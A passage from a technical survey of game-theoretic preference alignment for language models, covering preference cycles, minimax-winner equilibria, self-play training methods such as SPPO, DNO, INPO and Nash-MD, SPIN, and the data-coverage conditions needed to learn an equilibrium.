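| 0.01 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 31%, 13%, 56% |
| Approaching 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 29%, 14%, 57% |

With a penalty, the equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a tie against an opponent that ignores the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that always writes A beats the equilibrium policy 51.7% of the time.

The penalty also makes the two targets differ when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their scores differ by 2, and $\beta = 0.5$. The reward target produces the better response 98% of the time, but the equilibrium produces it only 68% of the time. The same $\beta$ restrains the equilibrium more because win rates can differ by at most 1, while scores can differ by any amount. The equilibrium would need a $\beta$ of about 0.095 to match the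 reward target here. Experiments that use the same $\beta$ for both methods therefore don't restrain them equally.

### How common are cycles?

Most available measurements of intransitivity come from model judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B on two preference datasets. For comparison, a judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

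Cycles are easier to find among many responses. Pásztor and colleagues collected 20 responses to each prompt from four models and found at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. However, they determined preferences by a majority vote among five reward models, trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two of the five favoured simpler and shorter responses, which can conflict with the other three. The reward models were also only 59–78% accurate on held-out comparisons, so the 57% figure doesn't show how often people's preferences form cycles.

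Theorems about random preferences give much higher figures. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people each rank $n$ responses in a random order, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three people. Both results hold even when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the popularity weights stay within fixed limits. With only three responses, they found cycles in about 6% of randomly drawn populations.

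These theorems depend on an unlimited supply of responses good enough to compete with one another. Most strings a language model could write are worthless, and nearly everyone would rank them below a sensible answer. Experiments are needed to measure how often people's preferences among the good answers form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Researchers also disagree about what a judge's cycles mean. *ELSPR* (2025) treats them as defects and removes them from training data, after earlier work found that changing the judge's prompt helped little. Consistent with this, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But asking judges to reason before choosing made their pairwise rankings more accurate and more cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*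 (2026) suggests instead that a model switches between several consistent orderings, and that cycles appear only when researchers pool its choices.

Mixing responses is a reasonable compromise when a preference cycle reflects real disagreement, but if the cycle comes from a judge's mistake, training toward the equilibrium teaches the model to give worse answers some of the time.

### The case for the minimax winner

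Voting theorists knew the minimax winner as the maximal lottery long before language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) credits Kreweras with introducing it and Fishburn with developing the theory.

One attraction of the equilibrium is that duplicates don't change the outcome. Suppose the dataset contains three copies of C, with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. B's average win rate rises to 55%, because B beats all three copies, and A's falls to 52.5%. The fitted score now puts B first, although the preferences haven't changed. The equilibrium still gives A 2/7 and B 1/7, and the copies share the remaining 4/7. Near-copies can do harm, though. If a rewording of C beats the original 51% of the time and does as well as C against A and B, it takes C's entire share.

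The equilibrium also responds smoothly to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. The policy that maximises reward always gives one response when a certain group makes up 32.3% of the population, just under a third, and always gives a different one when that group makes up 34.3%. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response a probability between 32% and 35%.

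When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies which other payoffs have this property, called Smith consistency. If the payoff is a continuous function of the win rate, a loss must be worth less than a tie, and the two sides' payoffs must add up to twice the value of a tie. Some preference models in use break the second condition because their two win probabilities for a pair don't add up to one when the order of the responses is swapped. Averaging over both orders fixes this.

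Many payoffs satisfy these conditions but give different mixtures, so Smith consistency doesn't determine which mixture is best. Using the log odds of winning as the payoff changes A's share from 29% to 25%, B's from 14% to 12%, and C's from 57% to 64%. A payoff that counts only which response has the majority gives each a third.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a more practical argument, based on how much users benefit on average. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes noisy Bradley-Terry choices based on it. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. Write $s$ for how sharply choices depend on utility. The minimax winner's distortion is

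$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With $s = 5$, this is 2.5, so users get at least 39% of the best achievable average utility. The proof relies on the equilibrium winning at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

No method can guarantee more if each user supplies only one comparison and there are many possible responses. For example, a small minority might strongly prefer one response while everyone else slightly prefers the rest. Users can then split evenly on every pair, so the comparisons don't reveal the minority's favourite, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others.

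A fitted reward has a worse guarantee, because its distortion can grow exponentially in $s$ under a KL limit. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most stored comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never writes. The scores fit those comparisons well but misrank the two responses that the policy can use. The exponential result therefore depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and the researchers leave open how large the distortion can be without that mismatch.

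### The case against it

Mixing responses does not protect minorities when one response wins a majority against every other. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the unpenalised equilibrium always selects the first. Even when preferences form a cycle, some responses can have zero probability. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which the only equilibrium assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

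Some researchers want a policy that reflects how strongly people favour each response, a goal called preference matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a policy produces each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences guarantees that this policy is the unique equilibrium. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can guarantee it, but for a language model that number is unknown and enormous.

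The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. With log odds as the payoff, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium of such a game matches preferences exactly if the Bradley-Terry model holds. But real reference policies are far from uniform.

Collecting better data may matter more than choosing a different game. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then optimise other measures of welfare, such as those that favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones.

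Randomizing answers is also a drawback when users need consistency. In the cycle, a user whose favourite is A would receive it only two times in seven.

### Taking turns instead of moving together

Pásztor and colleagues propose a rival game, Stackelberg learning, in which the players take turns. A Leader writes a response, then a Follower reads it and tries to write a better one. Without KL penalties, the objective is

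$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega} \; \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y \mid x)\, \omega(y' \mid x, y)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the Leader and $\omega$ is the Follower. In the worked cycle, the best Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader would therefore win 40% of the time with A, 10% with B and 30% with C, so it always writes A. Neither player needs to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual response and mixing cannot surprise it.

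The Follower can also help a user who keeps asking for another answer. In the example with three equal groups of parents, two independent samples from the Nash equilibrium include a parent's favourite explanation 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the Leader's response and one revision. A third sample raises the Nash figure to 70%, while a second revision completes the cycle, so the parent always sees their favourite.

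Pásztor and colleagues trained one model with 0.5 billion parameters to play both Leader and Follower, using a different prompt for each role. The Leader won 50.3% of comparisons with a model trained by a Nash method, effectively a tie. The Follower won 59.4%, but it had the advantage of improving on an existing draft, which requires generating a second response. The same preference function supplied the training signal and scored these comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the same responses.

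A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% as Leader and 44.6% as Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the Leader's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower's was only 61.9%. Part of that weakness predated this training, since the original model scored 59.9% when asked to revise its own answers.

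## How does self-play find the equilibrium?

Self-play raises the probability of responses that beat the model's own samples, then repeats the process with the updated model. When preferences form a cycle, the model can keep circling the equilibrium, and only the average of its past versions approaches it. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or an update that anticipates the opponent's next move, can make the latest version converge too. These guarantees assume idealised updates. Repeating DPO on fresh, carefully chosen pairs is the form of self-play closest to everyday practice.

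### One model on both sides

The preference game is symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and one wins whenever the other loses. If both start from the same policy and follow the same update rule, they stay identical, so the developer has to train only one model.

In each round, a response's score is its win rate against the current policy, $P(y \succ \pi_t)$. The next policy maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

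$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. This is the standard RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, the current policy as the reference policy and $1/\eta$ as $\beta$. Its solution therefore has the same form:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

This is the multiplicative weights update. In the earlier cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. If the policy starts by writing each response a third of the time, A, B and C win 60%, 43% and 47% of the time against it. With $\eta = 2$, the update multiplies their probabilities by 3.32, 2.38 and 2.54 and rescales them to 40%, 29% and 31%. B is now rarer, so A's win rate drops to 58%, and the second update raises A's probability by less.

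The table continues the calculation. The duality gap is zero only at the equilibrium, which is 29%, 14% and 57%.

| Updates | Current policy: A, B, C | Gap | Average of policies so far: A, B, C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40%, 29%, 31% | 0.17 | 37%, 31%, 32% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 47%, 23%, 29% | 0.13 | 40%, 29%, 31% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 59%, 9%, 32% | 0.08 | 48%, 21%, 31% | 0.11 |
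| 23 | 9%, 5%, 86% | 0.28 | 36%, 7%, 56% | 0.04 |
| 35 | 17%, 55%, 28% | 0.38 | 27%, 14%, 59% | 0.02 |
| 40 | 69%, 16%, 15% | 0.10 | 29%, 17%, 54% | 0.03 |

The policy first favours A, then shifts to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A. The loop widens over the 40 updates, with the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy rising from 0.14 to 0.50.

The average policy settles because the updates accumulate. After $T$ updates, the log ratio of two responses' probabilities has changed by $\eta T$ times the difference in their average win rates. If that log ratio grows much more slowly than $\eta T$, the two average win rates must be nearly equal, as the equilibrium requires. With $n$ possible responses, a uniform start and the best fixed step size, the average policy's gap is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n / T}$. For three responses, guaranteeing a gap of at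 most 0.01 takes about 22,000 updates.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Nash Optimization* that each exact update also beats the policy before it. Keeping the current policy would win exactly half the time with no KL penalty, so the new policy's win rate against it must be at least $1/2 + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)/\eta$. But this guarantee holds even when the policies cycle, so a model that keeps beating its previous version may be no closer to equilibrium. In the example, the policy after 5 updates beats the policy after 35 updates 58% of the time.

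### Why the last policy matters

Deploying the average policy means storing every past model and picking one at random for each prompt. A hundred versions of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the models' weights would not generally produce the same policy. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

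### Turning the update into a training method

Applying the multiplicative update directly to a language model is infeasible because there are too many possible responses. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning instead in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced self-play preference optimisation (SPO). Each sample's reward is the share of the policy's other samples that it beats. They tested SPO on simulated control tasks, and *REBEL* (2024) describes the version for language models. In that version, the current policy writes at least two responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares every pair to determine the rewards. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies. Rosset and colleagues argue that SPO is hard to scale because the reward changes along with the policy.

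A method called SPPO, whose name also stands for self-play preference optimisation, replaces reinforcement learning with regression. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists its steps. The current policy writes $K$ responses, a judge compares every pair, and training fits each response's log ratio to its estimated win rate $\hat P$:

$$L_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

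This follows from taking the logarithm of the multiplicative update and approximating $\log Z_t$ by $\eta/2$. The approximation is accurate for small steps. In the first update on the cycle, the three target probabilities add up to 1.01 instead of 1. With five responses per prompt, SPPO needs ten comparisons.

DNO (direct Nash optimisation), the method that Rosset and colleagues propose, works on pairs, so $Z_t$ cancels as it does in DPO. Write $g(y)$ for a response's log ratio, $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$. DNO fits a predicted preference, $\hat z$, to a target preference, $z$:

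$$\hat z = \sigma\!\left(\frac{g(y_1) - g(y_2)}{\eta}\right), \qquad z = \sigma\big(P(y_1 \succ \pi_t) - P(y_2 \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy $-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$, and minimizing it gives the multiplicative update. In the first round of the cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, but the target for A against B is 54% because it compares their win rates against the whole policy. The two training responses can come from any source, including a stronger model, but estimating their win rates requires opponents from the current policy. With exact updates, the average policy converges to the equilibrium.

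INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids estimating win rates. It samples two responses from the current policy, asks the judge which is better, and minimises a squared loss on the winner and loser:

$$L_{\mathrm{INPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

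A single comparison is a noisy measure of how a response does against the whole policy, but the errors average out over many pairs. Because both responses are sampled independently from $\pi_t$, the best fit is the difference between their win rates against $\pi_t$. The term in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ adds the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When $\eta\beta = 1$, the term in $\pi_t$ disappears and the loss is the ordinary IPO loss on pairs newly sampled from $\pi_t$.

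### How close is practical DNO to repeated DPO?

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues trained is much simpler than the theoretical one. In each of three rounds, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, the "teacher", writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six side by side on a six-point scale. A winner must score at least 5, and a loser must usually score at least two points lower than the winner, or one point lower if the winner is the model's own. Training uses the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference policy, and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds. The developer keeps whichever version does best on validation data.

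Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt practical DNO from its description in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and call it an iterative, on-policy form of DPO. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO samples one pair of responses for each prompt and keeps the reference policy fixed. Practical DNO instead chooses pairs from several candidates, adds a teacher's response, requires a minimum margin and resets the reference policy every round.

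Resetting the reference policy between rounds lets the policy drift further from where it started. If the rewards stayed the same and every round were solved exactly, three rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would move the policy as far as one round with a coefficient of 0.033.

Using the DPO loss is also an approximation. DPO treats the winner as certain to be better, a target of 1, but the DNO target can never exceed $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, because win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues therefore rescale the win rates and train only on pairs with a large margin. Tsai and colleagues note that a large gap on a rating scale need not mean a large gap in win rate, and nobody has measured how well the two agree.

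The scores raise a further problem when preferences form a cycle. Ranking the responses within one round is harmless, because win rates against the current policy also produce a ranking. But that ranking has to change as the policy changes, or training will keep pushing towards the same response. Scores for qualities such as correctness might barely change. In both studies, though, the judge gave the teacher's fixed responses lower scores as the model improved, which hints that the scores do change. Tsai and colleagues could not tell whether stronger competition or harder prompts in later rounds caused the drop. Their experiments did not test cyclic preferences, so they do not show that practical DNO finds an equilibrium when no single response is best.

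### Using the reference policy to stop the circling

A KL penalty towards the reference policy can pull the current policy out of its loop. With this penalty, the exact update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\; \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

In the cycle with a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 2$, the policy settles at 43%, 15% and 42% within 20 updates. This is the equilibrium of the penalised game, not the original one. A weaker penalty moves it closer to the original game's equilibrium but may not stop the circling. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the same step size, the equilibrium is unstable, so the policy never settles there. Halving the step size makes it stable, but when the policy is near the equilibrium, its remaining distance shrinks by only about 0.4% per update.

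INPO's exact update is this rule. Munos and colleagues note that the final policy converges under it, but the speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model.

Their own method, Nash-MD, removes that dependence by changing the opponent. The policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$$

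With a step size that shrinks over time, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the final policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. Because this bound applies to the final policy, the method doesn't need to store earlier ones. But with $\beta = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates.

For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact step with a policy gradient. The current policy writes $y$, the mixture writes $y'$, a preference model compares them, and the update follows

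$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The theorem ties the mixing weight to the step size and $\beta$, but the practical version leaves it as a setting to tune. A weight of zero gives plain self-play, and with a weight of one the model always plays against the reference policy. Sampling from the mixture is slow because both models must contribute to every token. Tiapkin and colleagues later left Nash-MD out of their language-model tests mainly for this reason.

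### Why online IPO is self-play

Online IPO applies the IPO loss to pairs of responses generated by the current policy, with one judgement per pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the average gradient of online IPO is the self-play gradient of the penalised game.

Recall that the IPO loss expands to $h^2 - h/\beta$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's, and that on fresh pairs $h^2$ gives four times the gradient of the reverse KL. The other term raises the winner and lowers the loser, and averaging over both possible winners leaves four times the gradient of the win rate, divided by $\beta$. Together,

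$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L_{\mathrm{IPO}}\big] = -\frac{4}{\beta}\,\nabla_{\pi}\Big[P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]_{\pi' = \pi}$$

The opponent $\pi'$ is a copy of the policy and stays fixed while the gradient is computed. At the penalised equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, so the average gradient is zero. Offline IPO lacks this property because its pairs come from an opponent that stays the same throughout training.

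The original proof gave no rate of convergence. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, but only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. A rate is difficult to prove because the best reply changes whenever the policy does, so an update that improves the policy against its current opponent can make it more vulnerable to a new one. Their analysis also requires batches to grow during training to control the resulting noise.

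With many prompts, the guarantee requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium. Ignoring constants, that is 100 million for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The guarantee also assumes that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, which holds for some simple policy classes but not for neural networks in general. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the condition on $\beta$ is necessary, but in their experiments on small games, online IPO sometimes moved away from the equilibrium during training.

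### Solving a series of easier games

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the condition with a proximal-point method. In each outer round, they add a second penalty, with coefficient $\beta'$, for moving away from the previous round's policy $\pi_k$. This gives an ordinary penalised game with a larger coefficient, $\beta + \beta'$, and a reference policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\beta')}\,\pi_k^{\beta'/(\beta+\beta')}$. Online IPO can solve this game reliably because the total penalty is strong. The extra penalty doesn't change the final answer, since it vanishes once the policy stops moving.

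Each round, if solved exactly, reduces the KL divergence from the equilibrium by a factor of at least $1 + \beta/(2\beta')$. With $\beta' = 10\beta$, this factor is 1.05, so a tenfold reduction takes at most 48 rounds. A larger $\beta'$ makes each round easier but increases the number of rounds needed.

The practical version, Nash Prox, has no separate rounds. It replaces $\pi_k$ with a slowly moving average of the model's weights and minimises an IPO loss on fresh pairs. The convergence proof covers the version with rounds, but not Nash Prox.

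### Anticipating the opponent

Self-play cycles because each update is computed against the opponent's last policy, which has already changed. An extragradient method first takes a trial step, then updates the original policy using win rates measured against the trial policy. EGPO (extragradient preference optimisation, 2025) applies this method to the penalised game. Its last policy converges, and each update needs only one gradient step. Tiapkin and colleagues object that EGPO needs pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical when responses are sentences.

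The optimistic multiplicative weights update saves half the work by reusing the previous round's win rates for the trial step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{t+1/2}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_{t-1/2})\big) \\
\pi_{t+1}(y) &\propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Near the equilibrium of the A, B, C cycle with $\eta = 1$, each ordinary update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 0.6%. Each optimistic update reduces it by about 0.6%, without a KL penalty towards a reference policy, so the distance shrinks tenfold in about 400 updates.

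In December 2025, Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that this holds for many games. After an initial period, the last policy's distance from the original equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update (linear convergence). Reaching a gap of $\delta$ then takes a number of updates proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, compared with $1/\delta$ for EGPO and $1/\delta^2$ for the ordinary update's average. Earlier work assumed a unique equilibrium and gave exponentially worse bounds.

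The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. The cycle meets this requirement, but a language model is unlikely to, because nonsense would have to tie with the best answers. The requirement also fails whenever one response beats all the others. The bound on the initial period grows with $1/p^6$, where $p$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, so with 1,000 responses this factor alone is at least $10^{18}$. Chen and colleagues believe that their bounds are loose. In their tests on games with 10 and 100 responses, the update did better than the alternatives, but they lacked the resources to test it on a language model. Their implementation samples pairs uniformly from all responses.

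### The methods compared

The guarantees in the table are for exact or idealised updates.

| Method | Responses used | Judgements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Two or more from the current policy | Every pair | Average policy approaches the original equilibrium |
| SPPO | *K* from the current policy | Every pair | Average policy approaches the original equilibrium |
| DNO | Pairs from any source, opponents from the current policy | Win rate of each response | Average policy approaches the original equilibrium |
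| Practical DNO | Five from the current policy, one from a teacher | One call that scores all six | None |
| INPO | Two from the current policy | One comparison | Last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium |
| Nash-MD | One from the current policy, one from the mixture | One comparison | Last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium |
| Online IPO | Two from the current policy | One comparison | Last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium if β is large enough |
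| Proximal point | Two from the current policy | One comparison | Last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium without that condition |
| EGPO | Uniform pairs, opponents from a trial policy | Win rate of each response | Last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium |
| Optimistic weights | Uniform pairs, opponents from a trial policy | Win rate of each response | Last policy approaches the original equilibrium if it uses every response |

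SPPO, DNO and INPO also assume that each round of training minimizes its loss fully before the next begins. Stopping early saves computation, but the guarantee no longer holds. In Chen and colleagues' small games, SPPO and two similar methods failed to converge with ten gradient steps per round, even after an extensive search over settings.

### Finding an equilibrium for one prompt at a time

Storing an average of policies is difficult only when each policy is a separate neural network. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) avoid this problem in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* by leaving the model unchanged and solving a small game for each prompt. The model generates $N$ responses, and a preference model compares every pair. A policy is then a list of $N$ probabilities, one for each response, which is easy to average.

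One of their algorithms, Best-of-Nash, finds the equilibrium among the $N$ responses by linear programming. The other, Nash Mirror Descent, runs an optimistic form of self-play on the same responses and returns the average of its policies. Both then draw the user's response from the final probabilities. With 64 responses, there are 2,016 pairs to judge, and neither algorithm needs any model calls after that.

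Both algorithms have a duality gap of at most a small constant times the preference model's error times a coverage constant. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The coverage constant is set by the policy that the base model covers worst, so it is enormous if any possible response is very rare under the base model. The number of samples required also grows with this constant. The method also has to sample and judge responses every time someone uses the model, whereas training requires this only once.

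### SPIN plays a different game

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) also trains a model against its earlier versions, but it uses no preference judgements. It needs a set of human demonstrations. In each round, the previous model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to the same prompt as a demonstration $y^*$, and training treats the demonstration as the winner:

$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \ell\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

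Here $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and $\ell$ is a decreasing function. If $\ell$ is the logistic loss, this is DPO with automatic labels. The method trains the model to write like the demonstrators, so it stops improving once the model's responses are indistinguishable from theirs. It cannot learn that one of the model's own responses is better. In Tsai and colleagues' third round of practical DNO, for example, 7,602 of the selected pairs favoured the model's response and 6,057 favoured the teacher's. The selection rule made it easier for pairs favouring the model to be chosen, but automatic labels would have got all 7,602 wrong.

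In their work on RLHF and DPO, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved that a linear version of SPIN is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. If $\ell(z) = -z$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\log \pi(y' \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the supervised loss. The second has no effect on average when the samples come from the current policy, because probabilities always add up to one:

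$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'} \nabla \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The self-generated responses therefore add noise to the gradient but don't change its average direction. This equivalence to supervised tuning depends on drawing fresh samples at every step. If the opponent stays fixed for a whole round, as in ordinary SPIN, the second term starts to lower the probability of the old model's responses. With the logistic loss, only the first step of each round points in the same direction as supervised tuning.

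*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SPIN becomes unstable as the model improves. If a generated response is identical to the demonstration, the two log ratios cancel and the loss doesn't depend on the parameters. This case overstates the problem for the logistic loss. When the model matches the demonstrators' distribution but individual responses still differ, the logistic loss is convex and its average is lowest if the policy doesn't change. The average linear loss is then the same for every policy, so it doesn't keep the policy where it is.

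SPACE, their alternative, trains the model to classify each response separately as human or generated, so the loss still depends on the parameters when the two responses are identical. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal model matches the demonstrators' distribution of responses. Like SPIN, SPACE teaches the model to imitate people's responses with fewer demonstrations, not to find which responses people prefer.

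## Does learning an equilibrium need wider coverage?

Learning the original equilibrium, with no KL penalty, requires wider coverage. Showing that a policy is unbeaten requires data on how its strongest challengers would do against it, so data that cover only the equilibrium policy are not enough. A KL penalty weakens this requirement by limiting the responses the challengers can produce, but some of the resulting guarantees are useful only when the penalty is strong.

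### Two problems with the same data

Suppose the reference policy produces response A half the time, response B half the time, and never C. The stored comparisons then involve only A and B, and each wins half of them. Two different sets of preferences fit these data equally well.

| Comparison | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 60% | 10% |
| B beats C | 10% | 60% |

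Always writing A is an equilibrium in the first problem, and always writing B is an equilibrium in the second. Each of these policies writes its response twice as often as the reference policy does, so its single-policy coverage constant is only 2. But the learner cannot tell which problem it faces, no matter how many comparisons it has.

If it guesses A and faces the second problem, C beats it 90% of the time. An even mix of A and B loses to C 65% of the time in both problems. The safest choice is to write A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, but some challenger still wins 56% of the time in either problem. That is a duality gap of 0.12, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

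Under a general preference model, A and B can tie while C beats one and loses to the other. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out because a tie means that A and B have equal scores, so they must do equally well against C. This helps explain why, when preferences follow that model, χPO only needs data that covers the policy it is meant to match.

The example is a smaller version of a four-response construction by Huang and colleagues. In both problems of that construction, the stored comparisons never include D, and A, B and C all tie with one another. In the first problem, D ties with A, always beats B and always loses to C. In the second, D ties with B and always beats A and C. Always writing A is an equilibrium of the first problem and always writing B is an equilibrium of the second, with coverage constants as low as 2.

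Huang and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems. They measure the gap on a scale twice as large as the one used here, so 1/8 corresponds to a challenger that wins about 53% of the time. The proof shows that every policy's gaps in the two problems add up to at least 1/2. Since the data are identical, the learner behaves the same way in both problems, so its expected gap must be at least 1/4 in one of them. The stated bound is 1/8 only because the proof ends with a general-purpose inequality.

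### Covering the challengers

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) had already found this problem in games where the two players can have different moves. In their example, each player has two moves, and the data show the payoff for three of the four combinations. The equilibrium depends on the fourth payoff, so no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25.

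They proposed a stronger condition, unilateral coverage, which requires data on each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other player could use. In a preference game, this means comparing the equilibrium policy's responses with every possible response. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) depicts the required data as a cross in the payoff table, formed by the equilibrium's row and column. If there are 1,000 possible responses and the equilibrium policy always gives the same one, the cross contains 999 pairs of different responses, compared with 499,500 in the whole table.

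Under unilateral coverage, the error of Cui and Du's pessimistic algorithm shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough in the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* notes that particular games can need less coverage, and that covering one well-chosen challenger is sometimes enough.

For language models, the saving from the cross is smaller than it looks, because nobody knows in advance which responses belong to the equilibrium. If both responses in each stored pair are independent samples from the reference policy, the unilateral coverage constant is

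$$C_{\mathrm{uni}} = \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y,\,y'} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is any challenger and $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium. For a single prompt, this is the global coverage constant multiplied by the single-policy constant. Unilateral coverage is then at least as demanding as global coverage, which language models do not meet in any useful sense.

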